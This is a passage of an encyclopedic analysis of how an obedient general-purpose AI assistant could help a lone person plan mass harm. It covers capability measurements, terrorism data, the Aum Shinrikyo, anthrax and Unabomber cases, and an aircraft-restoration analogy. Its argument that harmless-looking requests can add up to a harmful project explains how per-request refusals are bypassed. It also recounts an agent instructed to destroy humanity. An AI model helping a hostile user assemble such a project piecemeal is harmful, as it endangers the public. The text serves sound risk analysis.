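# Misuse of a general-purpose AI assistant by an individual planning mass harm

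## The obedient assistant, the hostile user and the argument about them

Misuse of a general-purpose AI assistant is the deliberate use of such a system to do harm. People use these assistants mostly for ordinary work, such as answering questions, writing software, planning and checking sums. This section concerns a narrow and extreme kind of misuse, in which one person or a very small group uses an assistant to plan the killing or serious injury of many people. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that people have worried about malicious uses of AI for decades, but that legislators and the general public began to share that worry only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The worry now affects practical decisions, especially about who should be able to use the most capable systems.

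One way to isolate the AI's part in the danger is a thought experiment about a person who wants to kill a large number of strangers, and who is patient, has no deadline and is good at running projects. This person has a general-purpose AI as a servant. It has no aims of its own in the matter, carries out the information tasks it receives, and finishes any well-defined task within minutes. The questions are how much closer the AI brings the person to success and what still stands in the way.

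An information task is work whose input and output are both information. For an amateur building a telescope, such tasks include choosing a design, calculating the curve of the mirror, planning the order of the jobs and, when the first image is blurred, working out the fault from a description of the blur. Buying the glass and grinding it are not information tasks. Grinding also takes tacit knowledge, a skill that people gain by practice and can hardly put into words.

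A task is well-defined when a competent stranger could do it from the request alone and someone could check the result. "Make me a good telescope" is too vague to qualify, so someone has to break it into precise requests, such as "Calculate the curve for a mirror of this width and focal length", then judge the answers and correct course. The thought experiment assumes a proficient user, meaning one who can do this.

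### What the servant is and is not

A search engine finds existing pages, but the reader must still choose the right ones, reconcile those that disagree and apply them to the case. An obedient AI assistant does that work too, and keeps doing it as the case changes. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares this help to technical support, in which an expert talks a layman through repairing a computer. The dangerous version would last weeks or months. Amodei worries more about this guidance through a process that would otherwise go wrong than about any fixed set of facts.

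A specialised scientific tool differs in another way, in that it turns one kind of input into one kind of output. For example, a program might forecast river levels from rainfall. Such a tool may outperform every human at its task and still be useless to someone who doesn't know what input to give it. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that performs a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Goldstein and Sastry also limit their framework to such systems and exclude those designed for a narrow harmful task. This breadth makes general-purpose AI dual-use, since people can use the same planning ability to design a telescope or to prepare something harmful.

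Engineers use "agent" for a model plus the software that gives it tools and lets it take many steps before reporting back. An AI servant can be an agent in that sense. *Malicious Use*, a 2023 text from a series on catastrophic AI risks, uses a stronger sense when it contrasts tools such as hammers with AIs that people build to pursue open-ended goals autonomously. A servant doesn't fit that sense, because it stops when it finishes its task. In a borderline case the same text describes, an open-source project turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent a month after the model's release in 2023 and instructed it to destroy humanity. The system collected some research and posted some tweets but made no progress toward that goal. A person set the aim and the machine chose the steps, whereas in the thought experiment the person decides both.

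Real assistants don't obey every request, because their developers train them to refuse some. It helps to treat refusal as a safeguard added to an otherwise obedient assistant. One can then assess separately how much the assistant could help a hostile user without the safeguard and how well the safeguard works.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

AI can cause harm that nobody intended. If an assistant makes an arithmetic error, an honest engineer trusts the figure, and a roof collapses, that is an accident. In misalignment, a system pursues something that neither its developer nor its user asked for. In misuse, the system may work perfectly, but it does what the user wants when the user wants something terrible.

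Authors classify AI risks differently. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions, which include unreliability and loss of control, and from systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, uses "misuse" for any catastrophe that stems mainly from human decisions and "accident" for events such as a takeover by a power-seeking AI. This very broad definition of misuse includes wars between states and permanent dictatorships, which Martin discusses most. *Malicious Use* distinguishes "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations from "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. The hostile user in the thought experiment falls in the bottom-up category.

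The distinction matters because progress against misalignment can make misuse worse. *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, a philosophical article, describes this as a dilemma, since methods that make it easier to give an AI the goals one intends also make it easier for malicious people to give it theirs. An unreliable assistant hinders a would-be killer as much as a student, and making it perfectly obedient removes that obstacle for both. "Obedient" is ambiguous here, since an assistant that refuses a user's request is usually obeying its developer, and the two kinds of obedience conflict when the user is hostile.

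### What systems of late 2026 can do

The servant that finishes *any* well-defined task in minutes is an idealisation. The best-known measure of how far real systems fall short of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates their chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

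A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can run unattended for two hours, or that it has an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks closely fit the definition of a well-defined task. They are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR likens the human standard to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do without knowing the project. Most are software tasks, and METR expects horizons to differ greatly in other kinds of work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so "minutes" is about right for a job that takes a person an hour or two but too optimistic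 for one that takes a week.

Until this autumn METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), with far longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

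The one-week time horizon is statistically uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor held for a 40-hour figure, the true value could be between about 17 and 92 hours.

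The other caution is that results on test tasks may not carry over to real projects, which are messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that time horizons estimated from METR's measure, at a success rate of 80%, were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes similar limits in METR's own update. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

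This gap is less reassuring for the thought experiment than it looks, because AI systems are weakest at deciding what to do next and at telling good work from bad, and a proficient user can do both for them. Such a user can also split a long project into short tasks, so the AI's time horizon only needs to cover the longest task that can't be split further. Some long tasks can't be split, and METR gives the example of repairing a complex system where every fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

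OpenAI puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* of 3 December 2026. OpenAI counted 900 million in February. Bengio and colleagues found that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably under a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These totals cover every grade of service, so they measure how widely assistants have spread, not how many people can use the strongest one.

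### How much harm counts as mass harm

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law makes an exception for information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so applying it means judging what the AI adds to what a person could have found anyway.

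Company policies have used much higher thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. An attack that killed sixty people could meet California's definition but fall far below both companies' figures.

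"Mass harm" here means anything from dozens of deaths or serious injuries upwards. How much difference an obedient AI assistant could make depends on the scale of the attack. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting without technical help, as Amodei observes, but the deadliest conceivable attacks have so far required rare expertise.

### The argument in five premises

The argument about obedient AI assistants applies an idea that Amodei takes from a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The idea is that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and society has been fairly safe from lone individuals because the same person seldom has both.

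1. A few people want to cause mass harm.
2. Much of the work they would need done consists of information tasks.
3. Such tasks can be combined into a whole project.
4. Lack of information and expertise is a main thing that stops these people.
5. The remaining barriers would not stop enough of them.

Therefore access to capability, meaning who can use an AI of a given ability and the information it supplies, largely sets the risk.

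Premise 1 requires only a few people who want mass harm. Amodei thinks they are even rarer among those with advanced training, who tend to have careers and settled lives to lose. The fear is that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would give the ability to people who have only the motive. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most violent loners may lack the patience for a project of many months, even with an AI to guide them, or may not like the methods the AI would make available. The thought experiment sets this objection aside by making its user patient. Outside the thought experiment, premise 1 has to be about people who want mass harm and would also persist.

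Premise 2 concerns what the work consists of. It can be true of a project that still fails at a single physical step, as building a telescope can fail because the mirror is badly ground. Premise 3 concerns composition, the joining of separate tasks into one project. Composition matters for safeguards as well as for ability, because each request may look harmless on its own.

Premise 4 is that would-be attackers fail largely because they do not know enough, so supplying knowledge and problem-solving would change the outcome. Researchers have tried to measure this effect in controlled trials as uplift, the improvement in a person's results with an AI over what the same person would achieve by other available means. Premise 5 deals with everything an information task cannot provide: money, materials, equipment, practical skill, and the nerve to continue when discovery is likely. The word "enough"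 is important in this premise because the share of attackers a barrier must stop depends on the harm they could do. Stopping nine in ten would be a great success against burglary, but if an attack could have thousands of victims, the one attacker who gets through may matter more than the nine who are stopped.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that an AI servant could do much of the work. By premise 4, the lack of such help is a main obstacle; by premise 5, the other obstacles are not enough; and by premise 1, there is someone who would take advantage. *Malicious Use* gives a strong, numerical version of the conclusion for one class of attack. It claims that the chance of catastrophe is proportional to the number of people who have both the skills and the access, so an assistant that multiplied that number would multiply the risk by the same factor.

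The word "largely" allows a weaker reading. Goldstein and Sastry stress that the likelihood of misuse depends on people's skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. Someone can accept this and still argue that intentions and physical barriers change slowly, while access changes within months as models improve, prices fall and developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unsupervised. On this reading, access accounts for most of the change in risk from year to year, even if it accounts for less of the total. Access can widen because more people get an assistant of a given ability, or because people who already have one get a better one. Better assistants also help trained people, who Amodei expects might then attempt something larger than they could have managed alone.

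## Individuals who have sought mass harm and why most failed

Premise 1 concerns people who want to cause mass harm and would keep working towards it for the months or years an attack takes to prepare. Desire, persistence and ability are separate traits, and such a person needs all three to succeed.

Wanting mass harm is different from wanting to kill. Most murderers have a particular victim in mind, and political movements that use violence usually need the goodwill of people who survive it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that this need restrains terrorist groups with close ties to a local population, which could lose recruits, resources and legitimacy if they killed indiscriminately. A person acting alone has no such following to lose, and may have stranger motives. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes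 a fictional scenario in which small groups try to kill everyone, some to get justice for past atrocities, some to clear the way for AI, some to end human suffering, and some because they enjoy the power. The scenario isn't evidence of how common these motives are, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that some people will always want destruction.

Ability includes knowledge, practical skill, money and equipment. Persistence means carrying on through boredom, setbacks and the fear of arrest, which is hard for someone whose wish to kill comes from a crisis that may pass within weeks. Even if the three properties were unrelated, few people would have them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 wants mass harm, one in 1,000 is able to pursue it and one in 100 would persist. Then one person in ten billion would have all three properties, which works out to less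 than one person in today's world population.

### What the counts show

The best data concern unconventional weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), some of which could in principle let a few people kill thousands. Terrorists have very rarely used them, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024).

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) uses two databases of such plots to compare formal terrorist organisations with lone actors and small independent cells. The lone actors' plots were cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of organisations, and their motives were narrower and more personal. They also tended to fit their ambitions to their capabilities. The lone actors in the data fell short of the "super-empowered individuals" some writers had feared, to whom new technology would give the destructive power of an organisation.

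START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, an account of a talk by Pinson at the University of Maryland's terrorism research centre, reports that lone actors and unaffiliated cells accounted for 14% of the perpetrators in 458 events between 1990 and 2011. Their plots ended in an attack 51% of the time, compared with 42% for formal organisations. The higher rate doesn't show that they were more competent, because modest plans are easier to carry out and a plan that one person gives up in private may never reach a database.

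START's data now run to 2024. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events since 1990, including plots that the plotters abandoned or the police stopped. Formal groups account for 64% of the events, individuals for 14% and small cells for 8%, while the type of actor is unknown in the rest. Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. These killed at least 546 people, or roughly two per attack, and injured at least 5,845. At least 43% of the attacks took place amid an active insurgency, a very different setting from that of one person working alone with a computer. The events have generally become rarer since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten.

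Experts have overestimated this danger before. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures and political scientists predicted an unconventional attack with mass casualties within five or ten years after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used chemical weapons in the 1990s. Binder's total is 546 deaths worldwide over 35 years, so no attack in the database killed thousands.

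That record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands had been constant, 35 years without one would rule out only a chance above about 8% a year, at 95% confidence. Even a 2% yearly chance, which would be terrible, would produce the same record about half the time.

Binder's second database covers 541 identified people who used or tried to use unconventional weapons between 1932 and 2024. Of these, 184 acted alone, 136 of them with criminal rather than ideological motives. Twelve of the lone criminals killed at least five people each, 203 in all, and only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. Killing several people by these means has therefore not required a doctorate. But the twelve averaged about 17 deaths each, far below the thousands of deaths that companies use to define catastrophe, so their cases show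 little about what an attack on that scale requires.

A third, smaller database covers 71 purely criminal events, mostly between 2014 and 2023, which caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Individuals were responsible for 87% of the events. Many attacked the public to hurt an employer or a business rival, and Binder notes that some of the events with the most casualties resulted from ignorance or indifference rather than intent. A premise about people who want mass harm therefore leaves out these offenders, even though they can cause a great deal of harm.

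All these figures come from public sources, which overrepresent countries with open courts. More than a third of the 541 people operated in the United States, and Binder thinks this mostly reflects how much American courts and newspapers publish. Information about education is missing for 393 people (73%). At least 105 of the other 148 had some university education, but reporters may be more likely to mention education when the offender has a degree.

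### Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and Kaczynski

Aum Shinrikyo had more money and staff than any lone attacker could hope for. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the cult's weapons work in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) with the help of insiders, some of them in prison. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It owned about two dozen properties there and had offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse and later wanted to bring one about. Bleek thinks the turning point was the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won only a handful of votes.

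The head of the biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult made repeated biological attacks and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. Bleek thinks that if one mistake hadn't stopped the cult, another would have. The staff lacked tacit knowledge of the work they were attempting, and the leaders had short attention spans and little interest in technical difficulties. The cult's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, however, killed 14 people and injured hundreds.

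Aum was very persistent, and much of that persistence came from its organisation. About a dozen members of the inner circle committed the crimes themselves. Each crime made the next one easier. It also made leaving harder, because everyone involved was now guilty. When a disillusioned follower tried to leave in 1989, members killed him. The police had chances to intervene. After neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

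The anthrax letters of 2001 seem to be the opposite case, with plenty of skill and no organisation. Someone posted them to American news organisations and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that investigations found the sender had specialised knowledge and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

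There are serious doubts about this conclusion. A US National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the material had come from. The government had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom it later cleared and compensated. Amodei writes only that Ivins "seems to have orchestrated" the attacks. If the FBI was right, a trained insider with years of experience killed fewer people than many untrained gunmen have. But he may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible, since some of the letters included advice to take an antibiotic.

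Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had great skill and patience. He held a doctorate in mathematics and taught at Berkeley before he gave up his career in 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. One early bomb could have brought down an airliner but did not. After that he mostly attacked individuals he associated with modern technology, which he hated. He worked alone and avoided arrest for nearly 20 years. The FBI found him after newspapers published his manifesto and his brother recognised the ideas and the style.

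Asahara wanted mass death, but his staff couldn't cause it by the means he preferred. Kaczynski's expertise was in the wrong field for mass harm, and he doesn't seem to have wanted it for most of his campaign. Whoever sent the anthrax letters had the right expertise but may not have been aiming for mass harm. Three famous cases can't show how common each of these patterns is, but in all three, intelligence and a grievance were not enough to produce mass harm.

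### Why intent and ability might be negatively correlated

The writer Holden Karnofsky suggests that the people who know how to make such weapons and the people who want to use them hardly overlap, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) restates this idea. Amodei suspects that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, so that people who have one are less likely to have the other. This claim is stronger than saying that both are rare, and it might be true for several reasons.

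A trained person has a career to lose, as Amodei stresses, and someone who gives things up easily is also unlikely to have finished the training. Social ties also deter. Scientists spend their days among colleagues who would notice odd behaviour, and it is hard to plan a massacre while living an ordinary life with friends and family.

The evidence on mental illness is mixed. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, an article about a shooting at Aarhus University, cites a comparison of 119 lone-actor terrorists with 448 members of groups. Past mental illness was 13.5 times as likely among the lone actors. One possible reason is that organisations turn unstable recruits away, leaving the least reliable people to work without help. But *Radicalisation in adolescents* describes a review that found confirmed diagnoses in only 14.4% of 1,705 radicalised adults,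 with rates in individual samples ranging from zero to 57%. The effect of mental illness on a person's capacity for long projects also varies from very slight to severe, so a diagnosis alone is a poor guide to ability.

The last explanation is that accomplices can expose a plot. A person without the necessary skills can recruit people who have them, but each recruit may talk, lose their nerve or go to the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone who knows about a plot has a one-in-ten chance of giving it away, independently of the others. The chance that the plot stays secret is then 90% with one person, 59% with five and 28% with twelve. Aum's inner circle had about twelve members and stayed together for years, partly because shared guilt meant that their chances of talking were not independent.

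Even people who act alone often give themselves away. The British defence institute RUSI (2016) found that 46% of lone-actor terrorists had revealed their extreme views or their intentions to someone else. Among religiously inspired attackers, 45% of these disclosures were to friends or family, compared with 18% among right-wing attackers. A disclosure helps only if the listener understands and reports it. According to CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11*, lone actors are still often harder to identify in advance because they have fewer connections that could expose them. Their lack of support also makes them less destructive.

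Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is a problem for the claim that ability and the wish to kill are negatively correlated. Amodei replies that this is to be expected if success requires a lot of ability, because those who succeed will be capable people, no matter how few capable people want to kill.

As a hypothetical example, a country has ten million adults, 10,000 of whom have the training for a difficult attack. One in a million of the trained people wants to cause mass harm, as does one in 100,000 of everybody else. The country can expect 0.01 trained people who want to cause mass harm and about 100 untrained ones. As long as the attack requires training, every successful attacker will be trained, even though trained people are ten times less likely to want mass harm. If a machine supplied the training to everyone, the number of people with both motive and ability would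 rise from 0.01 to about 100, a factor of 10,000. If training and motive were unrelated, the factor would be 1,000. The negative correlation between them therefore protects people today, but it also means that removing the need for training would multiply the number of capable attackers by more.

Accounting for persistence reduces the factor again. Suppose half of the trained people who want mass harm would see a long project through, but only one in 100 of the untrained would, since finishing a long training is a sign of patience. The machine would then raise the expected number from 0.005 to about one, a factor of 200 rather than 10,000. This result depends heavily on the share of unskilled people with murderous intentions who would stick to a plan for months, which nobody has measured.

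Nobody has measured the correlation between ability and intent either. Databases of attackers contain only people who tried, and estimating the correlation would also require knowing how many trained and untrained people want mass harm but never act on it. The claim is a plausible inference from what is known about the two groups.

Some cases count against the idea that capable people are held back by what they could lose. Kaczynski had already given up a promising career, so the fear of losing one couldn't restrain him. If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he did so while holding a job he could lose. Aum attracted graduates who felt their lives lacked purpose, which suggests that a good education doesn't always give people a stake in society. The attacks of 11 September 2001 took several years to plan, and Amodei cites the 19 hijackers as proof that ideologically motivated people can be very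 patient.

When a weapon is easy to use, traits that might be expected to go with low ability don't seem to make attackers less deadly. Lankford and Silva (2025), in *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters*, compared 56 socially isolated American mass shooters with 67 others who attacked between 2000 and 2024. The isolated shooters were more often unemployed (75% against 58%) and far more often had mental health problems (93% against 60%), yet they killed more people on average (9.5 against 6.5). Lankford and Silva left the 2017 Las Vegas shooting out of the average for injuries but apparently not out of the one for deaths, and that attack could change a group's average by about one death. Even so, the figures don't suggest that troubled and isolated attackers are less dangerous.

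### What an obedient assistant would change

A doctorate takes years, during which the student usually gains colleagues, a salary and prospects. An AI assistant would not make trained people more inclined to kill, but it can give other people some of the same knowledge without those ties. If people with the ability to cause mass harm really are less likely to want to, this wider access to knowledge is probably the most important thing an assistant changes.

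An AI assistant also reduces the need for accomplices. An amateur building an observatory might have to consult an optician, an electrician and a structural engineer, who would then all know about the project. With an AI assistant, the amateur could get much of that advice without involving them. In the invented example above, reducing the number of people needed for their knowledge from five to one would raise the plot's chance of staying secret from 59% to 90%. This calculation applies only to people who contribute information. People who lift, build or deliver things would still be needed and would be just as likely to talk.

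CSIS notes that most perpetrators of mass violence in the United States show warning signs beforehand, for instance by telling family or friends. Someone planning an attack who confides in an AI assistant may tell them less, while the company that runs the assistant could learn more if it reviewed the conversations. Whether this would help or hinder prevention depends on the company's safeguards, and if the model is open-weight, there may be no company monitoring its use.

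Better advice doesn't help someone who ignores it. Aum had plenty of money, but its leaders made poor use of what they learned. Members went ahead with attacks even though the group's own tests had indicated that one of its biological products did nothing. A competent assistant might have explained the failure and suggested what to try next, which is the kind of guidance Amodei fears most. But Asahara concluded from his failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

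Persistence is the hardest obstacle to assess. An assistant shortens the study and planning, so a project requires less patience. It can also divide the work into small steps and keep track of them for a disorganised person. It can't remove the waiting, the physical work that goes wrong or the months of fearing arrest. Aum dealt with these through group loyalty, money and threats, and a person working alone with an obedient assistant has none of those. The assistant doesn't supply the wish to kill either, and a purely obedient one wouldn't encourage or dissuade a wavering user.

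### Would attackers use the extra ability?

Most lone attackers use simple weapons. HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* analyses 923 ideologically motivated attacks by individuals between 2010 and 2024, about half of them in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Knives and other hand-held weapons were by far the most common means. Only a little over a quarter of the attacks killed anyone, and the average was about one death per attack. Many of these people could have used deadlier methods that need no special training, but did not. One could conclude that an assistant able to help with far more difficult methods would make no difference to them.

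That is probably right for most of them. Many were not seeking mass harm, and 40% of the attacks were on security forces rather than civilians. Others acted in a crisis or wanted the kind of violence they had seen on the news, and a research assistant offers little to someone who wants to be remembered as a gunman.

But lone actors don't always choose simple weapons because they prefer them. If they fit their ambitions to their capabilities, as Ackerman and Pinson found, some choose simple means because they know their limits, and might aim higher if they could do more. Binder provides some support for this. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 unconventional plots, and in 12 of these cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may also have first considered something more ambitious, though this is unproven. Anders Behring Breivik,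 who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, had advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek points out that there is no sign he obtained any or could have made them.

Preferences also change for reasons that have little to do with technology. Amodei observes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and then gave way to mass shootings, although no invention explains the shift. Violent people seem to copy whatever other violent people have recently become famous for. This supports the objection in the short run, because a new capability can go unused for years. Amodei would bet that biological attacks won't start as soon as they become widely possible. But violent people's disinclination to attempt them could disappear after one notorious success.

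The objection also has to hold for nearly everyone. If one in 100 of those 923 attackers had wanted something much worse and had used an AI servant to attempt it, there would have been about nine such attempts in 15 years, even if the rest had kept using knives.

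## How harmless information tasks add up to a dangerous project

Premise 2 is that much of the work an attacker needs done consists of information tasks, and premise 3 is that a person can combine such tasks into a whole project. Both are claims about complex projects in general, so we can test them on a harmless one. Our example is a hypothetical amateur who buys a vintage light aircraft in pieces, restores it alone in a barn and then flies it. The table sorts the work by function, with invented hours.

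| Kind of work | Example from the restoration | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising knowledge | Tracking down old manuals and extracting what applies to this model | 300 |
| Choosing among options | Deciding whether to overhaul the old engine or fit a newer one | 150 |
| Planning and scheduling | Ordering the jobs so that no finished part has to come off again | 150 |
| Diagnosing failures | Working out why the engine cuts out once it is warm | 450 |
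| Fitting parts together | Checking on paper that engine, propeller, fuel system and airframe suit one another | 350 |
| Hands-on work | Cleaning, cutting, riveting, covering the wings, flying | 600 |

The first five kinds are information tasks and take up 1,400 of the 2,000 hours. A real restoration would probably involve far more manual work, and the share of information tasks in harmful projects surely varies just as much. The boundary between information tasks and manual work is also less clear than a table makes it look. For example, an assistant can suggest why an engine cuts out, but somebody has to run the engine, listen to it and report back.

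### Why facts alone are worth less than diagnosis

A manual gives everyone the same facts, but someone repairing an engine has to find the fault in that particular engine. Suppose the trouble has 64 possible causes, all equally likely. Someone who checks them one at a time will need about 32 checks on average, while someone whose every test rules out half of the remaining causes will need six. Both have the same list of causes, so the difference comes entirely from how they choose and interpret tests. That is why the step-by-step technical support that Amodei fears would help a struggling amateur more than a very good library would.

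Fitting parts together is similar work. Twenty working parts can still make a bad aircraft, because they form 190 pairs and any pair may be mismatched. A newer engine may weigh more than the old one, which shifts the aircraft's balance and changes where the battery should go. The manuals for the engine and the airframe can both be correct and still not cover this conflict.

Some of these conflicts matter much more than others. *How Robust Is Your Project?* simulates a project as a network in which one failure can spread to whatever depends on it. Even when the simulation gave the network's points no resistance to spreading failures, a large share of them could not start a chain of failures, though the worst single failure spread to 446 others. With the highest resistance the simulation tried, the worst case fell to 13. If real projects behave like this, most individual facts make little difference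 to the outcome but a few matter enormously, so much of an expert's value lies in knowing which problems to worry about.

AI systems are better at some of these tasks than others. METR's example of a task that can't be split up is fixing a system in which every repair exposes another fault, which is a diagnosis problem. An assistant may therefore be least dependable at some of the work where its help would be most useful.

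### Where the danger lies

None of the restorer's questions is dangerous, and a harmful project can also consist largely of tasks that would be harmless in other contexts. The danger comes from how the tasks are combined and for what purpose. Two people could ask an assistant exactly the same questions for two years, one to restore an aircraft to fly and the other to restore one for a museum, and no one could tell from the questions which was which. Judging requests one at a time can therefore miss a harmful project, which is the main argument for monitoring whole accounts.

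American secrecy law has long dealt with a version of this problem. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, describes the "mosaic theory" as a basic principle of intelligence gathering, in which pieces of information that have little or no use separately can become significant when combined. For example, someone could infer a surprise party from a cake order, a blank evening in a calendar and a cousin's train ticket, though none of these reveals much alone. US agencies have used this reasoning to withhold documents that look innocuous, because an adversary might be able to combine them with others. According to Just Security, Justices Alito and Sotomayor have also supported some version of the theory in opinions about government monitoring, where the length of the monitoring and the amount of information gathered affect how intrusive it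 is.

Pozen considers the theory essentially valid but thinks agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify and that invite abuse, and more aggressively since the attacks of September 2001. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the theory as a description, which is uncontroversial, from the theory as an argument, which is how governments usually use it. The same distinction applies to premise 3. Harmless tasks can add up to a harmful project, but that doesn't mean a particular harmless question is part of one. A company that refused every question that conceivably might be would have to refuse the restorer too.

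The mosaic theory is about what pieces of information reveal when combined, and it assumes the adversary has analysts who can combine them. An AI assistant can do some of that work. It can also do new work, such as a calculation for a particular airframe, so the finished project may contain much that was never in any document.

### How much time an assistant saves

Suppose an AI assistant does the information tasks 20 times faster. The restorer's 1,400 hours become 70, and the total falls from 2,000 hours to 670, about a third of the original. Even if the information tasks took no time, the 600 hours of hands-on work would remain. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part originally took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

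An assistant working at five times human speed already cuts the total to 880 hours, which achieves four-fifths of the largest possible saving. The share of information work matters much more than further increases in speed. If 1,900 of the 2,000 hours were information tasks, a twentyfold acceleration would reduce the total to 195 hours. If only 600 were, the total would still be 1,430. Speed alone therefore greatly shortens a project only if Premise 2 holds in a fairly strong form.

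The calculation also assumes that handing over a task takes no time or effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies this assumption by treating a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step alone, have an AI do it and check the result, or let the AI use its result in the next step without a check. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. An AI might do the middle three steps in one go, and the data scientist would then check only the report.

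That single check makes a long run of AI steps attractive. Adding a neighbouring step to the run requires no extra checking, although it makes the final result somewhat less likely to be right. It can even make sense to give the AI a step that a person would do better, because having the person do it would split the run in two and require another check.

Hands-on work interrupts the run in this way. The restorer reads, cuts, measures, finds that something doesn't fit and goes back to the assistant to describe the problem. Demirer and colleagues found signs of the same effect in ordinary jobs. AI does consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance, and it does fewer of the steps suited to it in jobs where those steps are scattered than in jobs where an equal share of them is clustered together. They used a language model to work out the order of tasks in many occupations, but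 they found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. If describing problems and checking answers took the restorer a tenth of the original 1,400 hours, the total would be 810 hours instead of 670.

Surveys of office work also suggest that handing all of the work to AI is often undesirable. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a dataset called WORKBank, in which roughly 46% of tasks get a "green light" for automation and a similar share fall into categories where some human involvement is preferable. These judgements concern legitimate workplaces, though, and someone with no colleagues or customers to satisfy might accept much worse results.

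For someone working ten hours a week on evenings and weekends, 2,000 hours of work takes almost four years, while 670 hours takes about 15 months. Many people who would give up on a spare-time project in its third year could keep it up for 15 months. When the amount of work determines how long a project takes, needing less patience may matter more than the hours saved.

### Six stages in a row

Saving time doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will ever fly. The usual way to think about success is to divide a project into stages, all of which have to go right. If the stages are independent, meaning that success at one has no bearing on success at another, the chance of overall success is the product of the separate chances:

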